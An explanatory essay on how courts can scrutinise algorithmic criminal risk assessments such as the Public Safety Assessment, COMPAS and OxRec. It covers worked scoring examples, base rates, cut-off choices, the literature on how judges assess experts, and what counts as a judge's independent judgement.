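# Can courts review algorithmic risk assessments they cannot check? Independent judgement and the indirect-transfer argument

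## Risk scores and the courts that receive them

A risk assessment tool is a procedure, usually software, that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely some future harm is. In criminal justice the harm is most often a new offence, a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges see these estimates when they decide on bail, pass sentence, or hear prisoners' complaints about parole or leave. Ugwudike (2025), in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, traces the method to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 looked for factors linked to success or failure on parole, tested them on past cases and built a scale from them. For decades afterwards, most American assessments still relied on the judgement of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the US criminal justice news site The Appeal. Statistical tools have since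 taken over much of that work.

The judge who receives a risk score has usually not chosen the tool and often cannot inspect how it works. Can the court then review the score? If it cannot, is the decision made by the judge who signs the order, or by the government body or company that built the tool? Both answers depend on how the tool turns facts about a person's life into a score, which is easiest to see by doing the calculation.

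### A score worked by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an American tool for decisions about release before trial. It estimates how likely a person awaiting trial is to miss a hearing, face a new arrest, or face a new arrest for violence. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 past cases. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and many counties elsewhere also use it, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which trains and advises places that adopt the tool.

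The assessment uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours (minor offences), for felonies (serious ones) and for violence, hearings missed in the past two years, hearings missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Staff take all of this from official records and may not use anything the person tells them.

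Take an invented defendant. He is 22, and the police have arrested him for stealing a car. He was already awaiting trial on another charge, he has one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one hearing last year. The rest of his record is clean. The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give this result:

| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
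|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not counted | 2 | not counted |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **no flag** |

The last row shows the converted point totals. For missed hearings, a total of 3 or 4 points becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For new arrests, 7 or 8 points become a 5. The violence total produces only a warning flag, which appears at 4 points.

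A risk score is the number a tool produces. A risk band is the category that number falls into, and a cut-off is the score that separates one band from the next. In many tools the bands have names such as low, medium and high. In the PSA, the six steps of each scale are bands, since everyone with 7 or 8 points receives a 5.

Cut-offs matter most to people near them. If the police had arrested the same man after his 23rd birthday, he would not have received the two points for youth, and his score for new arrests would have been 4 instead of 5. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, 68 per cent of people who scored 4 were not rearrested, compared with 55 per cent of those who scored 5. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) bases age on the date of the arrest, not the date of the offence, so a delay of a few weeks by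 the police could have lowered his score.

Statistics also cannot determine where to set the cut-off for "high risk". A lower cut-off flags more of the people who will go on to offend, but also more of those who will not. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical.

### From score to recommendation

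The PSA itself makes no recommendation, so each place that adopts it writes a grid, the release conditions matrix, which assigns a level of supervision to each combination of the two scaled scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives this job to a local policy team, usually judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police officers and court staff. The level in the matrix is a presumption, and the judge should also weigh the charge, the arguments of both sides and the person's circumstances.

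The grid's recommendation for the invented defendant therefore depends on where the police arrest him. The grids in Tuolumne County (2024), from California, and Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* differ from each other. Both also differ from the grid in Calaveras County, California's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* and from the statewide grid in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024).

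| Grid | Arrested at 22 (scores 4 and 5) | Arrested at 23 (scores 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | Level 2 of 3, "Moderate": check-ins by phone | Level 1, "Low": court-date notices only |
| Tuolumne County | Level 3 of 4: monthly check-ins | Level 2: monthly checks of criminal records, no check-ins |
| Boone County Adult Court Services | Level 3 of 3: weekly check-ins | Level 2: check-ins at least twice a month |
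| New Jersey Courts | Monitoring level 3: a call and a meeting every other week | Monitoring level 2: a call and a meeting every month |

The facts and the arithmetic are the same in every row, but Calaveras County rates the man as moderate and Boone County puts him in its top level. Local crime does not obviously explain the difference. In Boone County's own figures, 74 per cent of people with a score of 5 stay free of arrest, compared with the 55 per cent that the two Californian counties take from the tool's developers. Boone County supervises him more closely despite its better record, although that supervision may account for part of the record.

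New Jersey uses more than a grid to turn a score into a recommendation. Completing the PSA is the first of twelve steps in its framework. A murder charge leads to "No Release Recommended" whatever the score. A 6 on either scale leads to the same recommendation if the law permits detention for the charge. Certain other serious charges raise the recommendation by one level. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises in *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) that a matrix should never include detention, and it also objects to automatic "bump-ups" based on the charge. New Jersey departs from this advice partly because its statutes require a recommendation against release for some firearms offences.

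Two groups thus produce a recommendation of this kind before it reaches a judge. Researchers set the points, which local users may not change, and local or state officials filled in the boxes. The official *PSA Scoring App* runs both stages together and prepares the report for the court, so a judge who reads "Level 3" sees a statistical estimate and a policy choice combined in one line.

### Checklists, regressions and machine learning

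Behind the PSA's checklist stands a regression, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome. In the usual form, logistic regression, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability of, say, a new arrest, each x is a fact about the person, and each b is the weight of that fact. The developers appear to have estimated the PSA's weights in this way and then rounded them to whole numbers for easy scoring, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

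Most tools now in use come from this older statistical tradition. In machine learning, by contrast, a computer fits many versions of a model to the data and keeps the one with the smallest error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for advanced machine learning in real risk assessment and found one case, a system that the Pennsylvania parole board has used. Ugwudike writes that several tools now rely on it. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the term has no precise definition and Ugwudike at one point counts logistic regression as machine learning too. The boundary has legal consequences in Europe, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dutch probation tool as a test case for where traditional statistics ends and artificial intelligence under the EU's AI Act begins.

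These tools differ in how much a court can inspect. A lawyer who has a checklist and its points can redo the sum and find a misplaced point. Checking a regression takes a calculator and the list of weights, but each factor still has one weight, so an expert can say how much of a score comes from, for instance, unstable housing. Pennsylvania's system is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions learned from a random part of the data. Age may count heavily in one tree and not at all in another, and its effect depends on the answers to other questions. Even if the parole board printed every tree, a reader would understand little more about how the system produced a score.

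Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this opacity may be one reason so few agencies have adopted such models. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. Machine learning does best with rich material such as images or text, but risk tools typically work from a short list of facts.

### Where a court meets a score

A judge may use the score in her own decision. Judges do this when deciding bail under the PSA and when sentencing in the United Kingdom, where a probation officer's pre-sentence report gives the risk scores and proposes a sentence. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool with undisclosed workings, subject to conditions. According to the summary in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*, the judge must have notice of the tool's limitations and must make the final determination.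 The score is one item among others that the judge considers, and she may give it no weight.

In other cases, the court reviews a decision that an official has already made. A prison has refused leave, a parole board has refused release, or an immigration officer has ordered detention, and the file contains a risk band. Catalan law, for example, requires a risk assessment before any prisoner's definitive release, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons use. In many legal systems, the reviewing judge asks whether the official acted lawfully and on adequate reasons, rather than deciding afresh whether the prisoner is dangerous. If the official's reason was the risk band, the judge can review it only as far as she understands how the tool produced it. The Victorian commission expects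 many more cases of this type. It cites a New South Wales survey that counted 136 automated decision systems in use, on trial or planned across 77 government departments and agencies, most of them meant to support officials rather than replace them.

Third, a claimant can challenge a whole system. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police in London faced legal action over its Gangs Violence Matrix, which gave people a risk rating that informed the police's use of stop and search. Such a claim concerns everyone the tool has rated. The court has to ask how the designers built the tool, what data they used and whom it harms, and it cannot avoid these questions by giving the score little weight in one case.

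A dispute about one person's risk ratings can also be about the tools that produced them. In Ugwudike's account of *Ewert v Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner had failed to obtain parole after tools rated him a high risk. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed with him that the tools left out cultural factors relevant to Indigenous people. His complaint began with his own ratings, but the fault he alleged was in the tools and would affect any Indigenous prisoner they rated.

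### Three sources of opacity

A tool is opaque when a court cannot see or follow how it works. *How the machine thinks*, Burrell's widely used analysis, separates three kinds of opacity: secrecy, where companies or states deliberately hide how a tool works; lack of skill, where people don't have the technical knowledge to understand it; and complexity, which arises from the nature and scale of machine learning itself. These call for different remedies, so it helps a court to know which kind it faces.

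Some tools are opaque because the people who know how they work keep it secret. An order for disclosure would end this kind of opacity. The owner may want to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system, as SCL's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* notes. COMPAS is the standard example. Its maker does not disclose how the tool weighs the factors, according to a passage from the *Loomis* litigation quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

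Disclosure helps only readers who can use what they receive. The Dutch probation service has used a tool called OxRec since 2018, State Secretary for Justice van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*. The results feed into the service's advice to judges and prosecutors. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that the tool had applied the formula for prisoners to suspects and the formula for suspects to prisoners. It also criticised the tool's reliance on old Swedish data. Seena Fazel, the Oxford psychiatrist who led the tool's development, rejected that criticism and told NL Times (2026) that the model had been revised for the Dutch population and the results published in an open-access journal. If so, the swapped formulas are stronger evidence of the limits of disclosure, because somebody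 with the publication, a few case files and enough statistics could in principle have recalculated some scores and noticed the error. Nobody knows how many court decisions it affected, because the inspectorate did not investigate how far judges had adopted wrong advice, according to Privacy-Web, a Dutch site on data protection.

A complex model can be hard to explain even when its owner has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert, as with Pennsylvania's random forest. A statistician can test how often such a model is right and measure how its output changes when one input changes, but she cannot give the short chain of reasons that a judge would expect from a witness.

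The PSA has none of the three. Its factors, points and cut-offs are public, and anyone who can read a criminal record and add single digits can follow it. The tool's rules forbid staff to calculate live scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, but they also require every report to show the result for each of the nine factors. The defence can therefore repeat the sum, which is worth doing. Under the scoring manual, a man who misses one morning in court on which two of his cases were due has two missed hearings, even if he was in hospital at the time. The second would raise the invented defendant's score for missed hearings from 4 to 5. If New Jersey's staff count in the same way, he would then move on the state's grid from regular meetings to home detention or an electronic tag. His lawyer can see exactly what caused the change and can ask the judge to disregard it.

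An equally simple checklist can still be closed to the court. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Decision Making Framework (DMF) Matrix (Arizona Sites)* (2015), an early grid for the PSA, instructed courts to add the two scaled scores together. A total of 9 or more fell in the red zone, which meant maximum conditions if the judge released the defendant at all. The invented defendant, with a 4 and a 5, would have just reached that zone. Anyone could have checked this without training, but the page was marked "CONFIDENTIAL, DO NOT COPY OR REDISTRIBUTE". Secrecy was the only obstacle, and publication removed it. Checking whether a pending charge deserves three points is harder, because it requires validation (testing a tool's predictions against what people later did) rather than repeating the sum.

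## What checking a risk score involves, and how much of it a judge can do

In 2019 a Barcelona court granted a prisoner three days' leave, although RisCanvi, the tool that Catalan prisons use, had rated him a medium risk for reoffending and the prosecutor argued that this ruled leave out. *El uso de sistemas predictivos automatizables en la actividad decisional* (Madrid Pérez, 2024) reports that the judges treated the rating as guidance only and pointed to a joint assessment by a psychologist and a lawyer, who had found the risk to be low. In the passage it quotes, the judges did not ask whether the medium rating was correct.

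So a court can overrule a score without checking it. Scrutiny is checking that could reveal an error in the score and change what the court does with it. Errors can enter at several points, and checking each point means asking a different question.

### Six checks

| Question | What the court needs to see | Can a judge without technical training answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts about this person right? | The inputs, the criminal record and the scoring rules | Yes |
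| Does the tool predict what the law asks about? | The developers' definition of the outcome, and the period they counted | Yes |
| Did anyone validate it on people like this one? | The validation study | In part |
| How often is it wrong, and in which direction? | Counts of right and wrong predictions | Yes, with arithmetic |
| Who set the cut-off, and which errors did they accept? | A record of the decision and its reasons | Yes |
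| Does the software compute what its makers claim? | Test cases with known answers, or the source code | Only for a simple, public checklist |

Courts routinely establish facts about people. With the PSA, the judge compares nine answers with the official record. Other tools use ratings that a psychologist or prison officer makes after an interview, such as whether a prisoner accepts responsibility for the crime. The judge can ask for the reasons behind such a rating and hear the prisoner's reply, but two careful assessors might disagree, and no record would prove either wrong.

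A judge is better placed than a statistician to decide whether the tool predicts the outcome that matters in law, because that is a question of legal interpretation. The PSA estimates the chance of a new arrest, but the police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. A missed hearing also differs from flight, since a defendant may be absent because he is in hospital. The period matters too: a court deciding on three days' leave should ask over how many months or years the developers counted new offences. A score may also cover only some of the factors a statute lists. The PSA leaves out employment, although *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 directs American judges to consider it as well as criminal history.

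Validation is harder for a judge to check. She can read where and when researchers carried out a study and whom they included, and she can notice that the defendant does not resemble those people. The dispute in *Ewert v Canada* was about this kind of mismatch, as was the criticism of the Dutch tool OxRec for relying on old Swedish data. It is much harder for her to tell whether the study is large enough, or whether the researchers lost track of too many participants. A study of thousands may include only a few dozen people of the defendant's age, sex and background. Differences between places can also be large, as Boone County's figures for the PSA show.

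An error in the software may not be visible in the printed score. When OxRec applied the prisoners' formula to suspects, a judge looking at a single result would probably not have noticed. An expert can find such errors by reading the source code, or by entering invented people whose correct scores she already knows. Anyone can run the second check on the PSA, because its points are public. If the formula is secret, only the owner knows the correct scores, and outsiders may get access only on the owner's terms. In *Flores v Stanford*, a New York case, the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality on the expert witness who was to examine it, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Writing about fairness, they conclude that evaluating a tool's results is more practical than evaluating its inner workings, at least in the short run.

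### What "high risk" means in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people are about to leave prison and 100 of them will reoffend within two years. A tool flags 70 of those 100 as high risk. It also flags 270 of the other 900.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

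A false positive is a person the tool flags who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person it does not flag who does. In this example, the tool flags 270 of the 900 people who will not reoffend and does not flag 30 of the 100 who will, so both error rates are 30 per cent. Yet only 70 of the 340 people flagged will reoffend, or about 21 per cent.

A judge who hears that this tool is "70 per cent accurate" could easily conclude that a man with a flag has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending. The true figure is much lower because people who will not reoffend outnumber the others nine to one, so a 30 per cent error rate among them produces most of the flags. The share of the whole group who reoffend, here 10 per cent, is the base rate. If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, then the share of people with a flag who reoffend is

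b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f] = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21

The flag is still informative, because people with one are about four and a half times as likely to reoffend as people without one, fewer than 5 per cent of whom do. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how informative the flag is. The tool classifies 700 people correctly, whereas a rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

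A judge can calculate the 21 per cent from two error rates and the base rate, without seeing the source code. The code alone would not be enough to work it out, because the figure depends on what people did after their release. A vendor can hand over the counts while keeping the formula secret, so a trade secret is a weak excuse for withholding them.

The calculation gives an average for everyone with a flag and cannot show whether this prisoner is one of the 70 or one of the 270. The counts also come only from people who were free to reoffend, who may differ from those whom courts or parole boards kept in prison.

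The share of flagged people who reoffend also varies from prison to prison. If the same tool, with the same error rates, is used in a prison where 300 of every 1,000 people reoffend, it flags 210 of them and 210 of the other 700, so half of the people it flags reoffend. "High risk" would therefore mean a one in five chance of reoffending at the first prison and a one in two chance at the second. Specialists also argue about these distinctions. Madrid Pérez cites a critique of RisCanvi's predictive ability by the Spanish scholar Martínez Garay, who insists on the difference between the share of reoffenders whom a tool flags and the share of flagged people who reoffend. The Catalan government's centre for legal studies has since published a reply.

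The direction of an error affects who is harmed. A false positive may keep someone in prison who would have done no harm, and a false negative may lead to the release of someone who then hurts a stranger. Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups. Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* summarises the best-known finding, which comes from a 2016 investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that white people were half as likely as people of colour to have a high-risk rating. Other researchers analysed similar data with a different measure and found no racial bias.

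Both results can be correct. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 future reoffenders in the first and 300 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 70 per cent of the future reoffenders, and half of the people it flags go on to reoffend. A flag therefore indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups. But the tool also flags 70 of the 900 people in the first group who would not reoffend, about 8 per cent, and 210 of the 700 in the second, or 30 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that it is almost impossible to satisfy several such fairness criteria at once. A statistician can report both the share of flagged people who reoffend and the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, but which measure should matter is a legal question.

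### The cut-off as a value choice

The example so far has taken the cut-off as given. Suppose that the people who run the tool could have put it higher or lower, with these results:

| Cut-off | Future reoffenders flagged (of 100) | Others flagged (of 900) | Share of people with a flag who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Middle | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| Low | 85 | 450 | 16% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle catches 30 more reoffenders but also flags 180 more people who would have done no harm, or six for each extra reoffender caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches 15 more reoffenders and flags another 180 such people, or twelve for each. Someone who chooses the middle cut-off has in effect decided that catching one more reoffender justifies needlessly flagging six people but not twelve.

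Data cannot show that six is acceptable and twelve is too many. The answer depends on how serious the feared offence is and on what happens to people who are flagged. Six needless phone calls to prevent one burglary may be justified, but six needless years in prison would be hard to defend. Courts weigh liberty against public safety all the time, so a judge is at least as well qualified to assess the choice as the people who made it. The more likely obstacle is that nobody wrote down their reasons. Madrid Pérez warns that predictions can contain value judgements hidden by an appearance of objectivity, and that an authority which acts on a prediction endorses those judgements. A judge who detains everyone in the top band has adopted somebody's view of how many errors of one kind are acceptable to avoid one of the other, perhaps without knowing it.

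### Can a layperson rationally choose between experts?

Some checks are beyond most judges, especially assessing the quality of a validation study and verifying that complex software is correct. A court can hear experts on these questions, but if one says the study is sound and another says it is worthless, the judge has to choose between them. Several philosophers have doubted that she can do so rationally.

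According to Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued in two papers (1985, 1991) that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. The layperson usually lacks the expert's premises, cannot tell how well they support the conclusion, and does not know the objections other specialists would raise. Hardwig still thought that people can gain knowledge in this way. But blind trust seems to leave them without a reason to believe one expert rather than another.

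In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer uses this to criticise the courts. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree over whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the dispute, twelve people who know no mathematics listen to both groups and decide who is right. Nobody who wanted the truth would choose this procedure, yet courts do something disturbingly similar whenever scientific witnesses contradict each other.

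Brewer argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to choose between competing scientists on grounds connected with the truth. Judges and jurors mostly lack this understanding, he says, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Such choices are "epistemically arbitrary". Legal conclusions that depend heavily on them are often arbitrary too, and so unjustified even by the law's own standards. They fail the standard Brewer calls intellectual due process. Under this standard, a court's reasoning, as well as its procedure, must not be arbitrary towards the person it judges. The law professor Erica Beecher-Monas later applied the idea to American judges who, in her view, skip the science and rely on rules of convenience, and so admit baseless evidence and exclude evidence that scientists find uncontroversial.

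This argument does not apply to much of the dispute over a risk score. If one witness says that a flagged prisoner has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending and another says 21 per cent, the judge can do the arithmetic to see who is right. Brewer's charge is strongest where the judge would have to assess the design of a study or the behaviour of a program.

Even there, Goldman thinks the doubters overlook that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons for believing that the expert's are good. A juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, he suggests, a novice can look for indirect signs of expertise. He lists five: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what assessors of expertise think of them (including the credentials they award), what interests the experts have,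 and how often they have been right before.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects the problem as Goldman framed it. It distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue oneself and assessing the people who testify. A court reviewing a risk score can do some of both, so it needs indirect signs less than a juror hearing two chemists disagree. But it also faces a difficulty that Goldman did not consider, because the "expert" is partly software.

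### Goldman's five signs, applied to software

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can assess it and exoteric if a novice can too. Even when all the important statements are esoteric, a judge can learn something from watching experts argue. She may notice that one witness answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as weak evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem to know more than they do. A risk tool provides even less evidence, because it cannot answer objections. Its developer might answer them, but only if somebody appears in court to object. The PSA offers a little more than most tools because its report lists exoteric facts, such as two missed hearings, but the claim that these facts deserve a certain number of points is still esoteric.

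Agreement among experts seems more promising, but it is easy to overrate. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes don't meet this condition, since they would agree with him whether or not he was right, so even a thousand of them add no evidence.

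Suppose a second tool, with the same error rates as the first, also flags one of the 1,000 prisoners whom the first flagged as high risk. If the two tools make their errors independently, the second will flag 49 of the first tool's 70 correct flags and 81 of its 270 false positives. Of the 130 people flagged by both, 49 will reoffend, so the man's risk rises from 21 to 38 per cent. If the second tool copies the first, his risk stays at 21 per cent. If the tools' developers used similar police records, his risk will probably be somewhere in between. Likewise, thirty counties using the PSA would not be evidence that thirty experts agree, since all the counties use the same table of points.

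Similarly, a probation officer who agrees with a score after seeing it may not be giving an independent opinion. Madrid Pérez describes Virginia Eubanks's research on American social services, where caseworkers tended to think they had missed something when their own assessment differed from the algorithm's. In Barcelona, the psychologist and the lawyer disagreed with RisCanvi, which probably made their view more informative.

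The nearest thing software has to a degree or professional licence is approval by outsiders, through peer review, certification or validation by independent researchers. A judge can ask for evidence of such approval without understanding the statistics, but there may be no official standard for it. Garrett and Monahan write in *Judging Risk* that criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, has no detailed regulations on the content of risk assessments, their peer review or how courts should review them.

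Interests are easier to investigate. The tool's vendor wants to sell it, and the agency that bought it may want to defend the purchase. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Any judge can ask who paid for a risk tool's validation study and who carried it out. An interest in the result does not prove that a study is wrong. Developers often know their tools best, and the Oxford psychiatrist who defended OxRec against the Dutch inspectorate may well be right about the Swedish data.

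Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can have. Few people today can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others do not. He concedes that a juror can rarely look up a witness's record. A risk tool's record should be easier to check than any human witness's, since the tool makes thousands of predictions in the same form and a computer can store them all. The table of 1,000 prisoners is a track record of this kind.

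Three things can weaken a tool's track record as evidence. A single success proves little, because a prediction that someone will or will not reoffend is easy to get right by luck. The record also belongs to one version of the tool, so earlier results count for less after an update. And courts may prevent the outcome that would test the prediction. A forecast does not affect whether it rains, as Madrid Pérez observes, but a prediction about a defendant can affect what happens to him. If judges detain everyone the tool flags, nobody will find out which of them would have stayed out of trouble, so the tool's false positives will go undetected.

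Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. He was treating verdicts that his own testimony had helped to produce as proof of his accuracy.

Often a court has one score and no rival expert. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what someone presents to them as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman replies that facts about the source can quickly remove this entitlement. Someone who hears a man describing passing cars may believe him, until she sees that he is blindfolded. A judge needs no statistics to see that she is in much the same position when she learns that nobody has validated a tool on people like the defendant.

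### What judges know about scientific method

Brewer's argument depends on the factual claim that most judges do not understand how science works. The evidence comes mainly from the United States, where the Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Court suggested that judges consider whether a theory is falsifiable (whether some possible observation could prove it wrong), what its error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it.

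*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges, and 71 per cent of those approached for the initial telephone interview took part. Only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and 4 per cent of error rate. According to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, 91 per cent thought the gatekeeping role was appropriate for judges, but only 52 per cent felt that their education had prepared them for it.

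The 4 per cent figure weakens the hope that judges will check risk scores, because the base-rate calculation requires error rates. But the survey is a quarter of a century old, and it asked judges to explain the concept over the telephone, which is harder than reading a table of four numbers. It shows that judges had not learned the idea, but it does not show that they were unable to learn it.

*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges can spot a flawed study. Florida judges read a description of research that an expert wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. The research was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a researcher whose expectations might have influenced the participants. The descriptions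 also varied in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Seventeen per cent of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the flaws nor publication affected that decision.

Scientific training helped a little. Judges who had it rated the sound study higher, and the confounded study lower, than untrained judges did. It made no difference to their ratings of the studies with a missing control group or a possibly biased experimenter. The flaws in a validation study are of this subtler kind, so scientific training probably won't help judges much in checking one.

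A later experiment was closer to risk assessment because it concerned a psychological test. Chorn and Kovera (2019), as summarised by Palo Alto University, asked 111 judges and 95 lawyers to assess an expert's evidence about a person's intelligence. The test was either highly reliable or unreliable, and in one version the psychologist had expected a particular result. Neither difference affected the judges' decisions or their ratings of the test's quality. The lawyers noticed poor reliability but were no more likely to try to exclude the evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera recalls an earlier study in which 95 per cent of lawyers said they would challenge the expert's evidence, whether or not the research was sound. A judge can therefore infer little from a defence objection about whether the evidence is flawed.

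Judges seem to know more than most other people in the courtroom. A national survey summarised by the American forensic statistics centre CSAFE (2025) found that judges underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than laypeople and lawyers do. Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence. But the 41 state judges interviewed for *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* were strongly influenced by a forensic method's general reputation, one of the signs that Brewer considers arbitrary. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that federal judges overestimate their own abilities and so see no need to appoint a neutral expert.

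Recent surveys about judges and AI cover the use of AI tools and training in AI, not the ability to check a risk score. A judge may use a chatbot every day without ever having seen a table of false positives. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, most often for legal research. Some 45 per cent said that their court's administration had offered no training in AI, and another 16 per cent were unsure. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts knows of no state court system that requires such training. In a UNESCO survey cited by UNDP, the UN's development agency, 44 per cent of judicial staff worldwide used AI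 tools and 9 per cent had received any training or guidance from their institution. That survey asked about generative AI and covered just over 500 people in 96 countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024).

There is less research on how judges read risk bands, but it is more relevant here. McPhee, in *What's risk got to do with it*, studied judges and probation officers deciding whether to send young offenders away from home. They did so more often when they thought reoffending was more likely, but they appeared to interpret the risk bands in their own way instead of using the reoffending rate for each band. Two judges can therefore read "high" on identical reports and have quite different probabilities in mind. Printing the reoffending rate beside the band may help. *Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople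 and Experts* (2026) found that people estimate risk better when they know how common reoffending is.

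## What counts as a judge's independent judgement

A judge exercises independent judgement when she decides a case for reasons that she has weighed and can answer for. Understanding a risk score is not enough, because she may understand it fully and still let it determine her decision. She can still rely on experts, as judges often do with doctors and surveyors. If she accepts a doctor's conclusion because the evidence convinced her, she has made up her own mind.

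Lawyers more often speak of judicial independence, which concerns the judge's position rather than her thinking. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* describes it as separation from government and parliament and, more broadly, freedom from every source of power or influence in society, including commercial interests. Secure tenure protects this institutional independence, but a judge who has it may still sign every order a program proposes without exercising independent judgement. A judge on a short contract lacks that protection, but she exercises independent judgement if she studies a score and rejects it, even if she loses her job as a result.

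Legal power to decide is different again. In *AI and the Judicial System* (Niall 2025), the Chief Justice of Victoria calls making orders the most important thing judges do, because an order authorises the government to imprison or evict people. A signed order has that effect even if the judge gave it no thought.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

A thought experiment from the philosophy of punishment is meant to isolate what a judge's own reasoning adds to sentencing. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and works out the sentence herself. Judge Joe always adopts the answer of a program that is as good at sentencing as she is. He has the power to overrule it but never exercises his own judgement. Because the program is assumed to be this good, bad software cannot explain anything that is missing from Joe's way of sentencing.

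According to the argument that accompanies the example, Joe's sentences lack condemnation. A sentence communicates to the offender and the public how wrong the crime was, which requires someone to condemn it. When Judy gives one burglar three years and another one year, the difference expresses her view that the first crime was worse. Joe has formed no such view. People can fairly ask him why he trusts the program, and they can blame him if he chose a poor one, but the individual sentences do not express his own condemnation. If the program had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, Joe's sentences would be biased even if he was not.

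This argument protects judges less than it first appears to, because it requires only that someone with standing to speak for the community control the sentence. Its author accepts that public officials who design the program could fill that role, which means a community could go on condemning its criminals without any judge exercising judgement.

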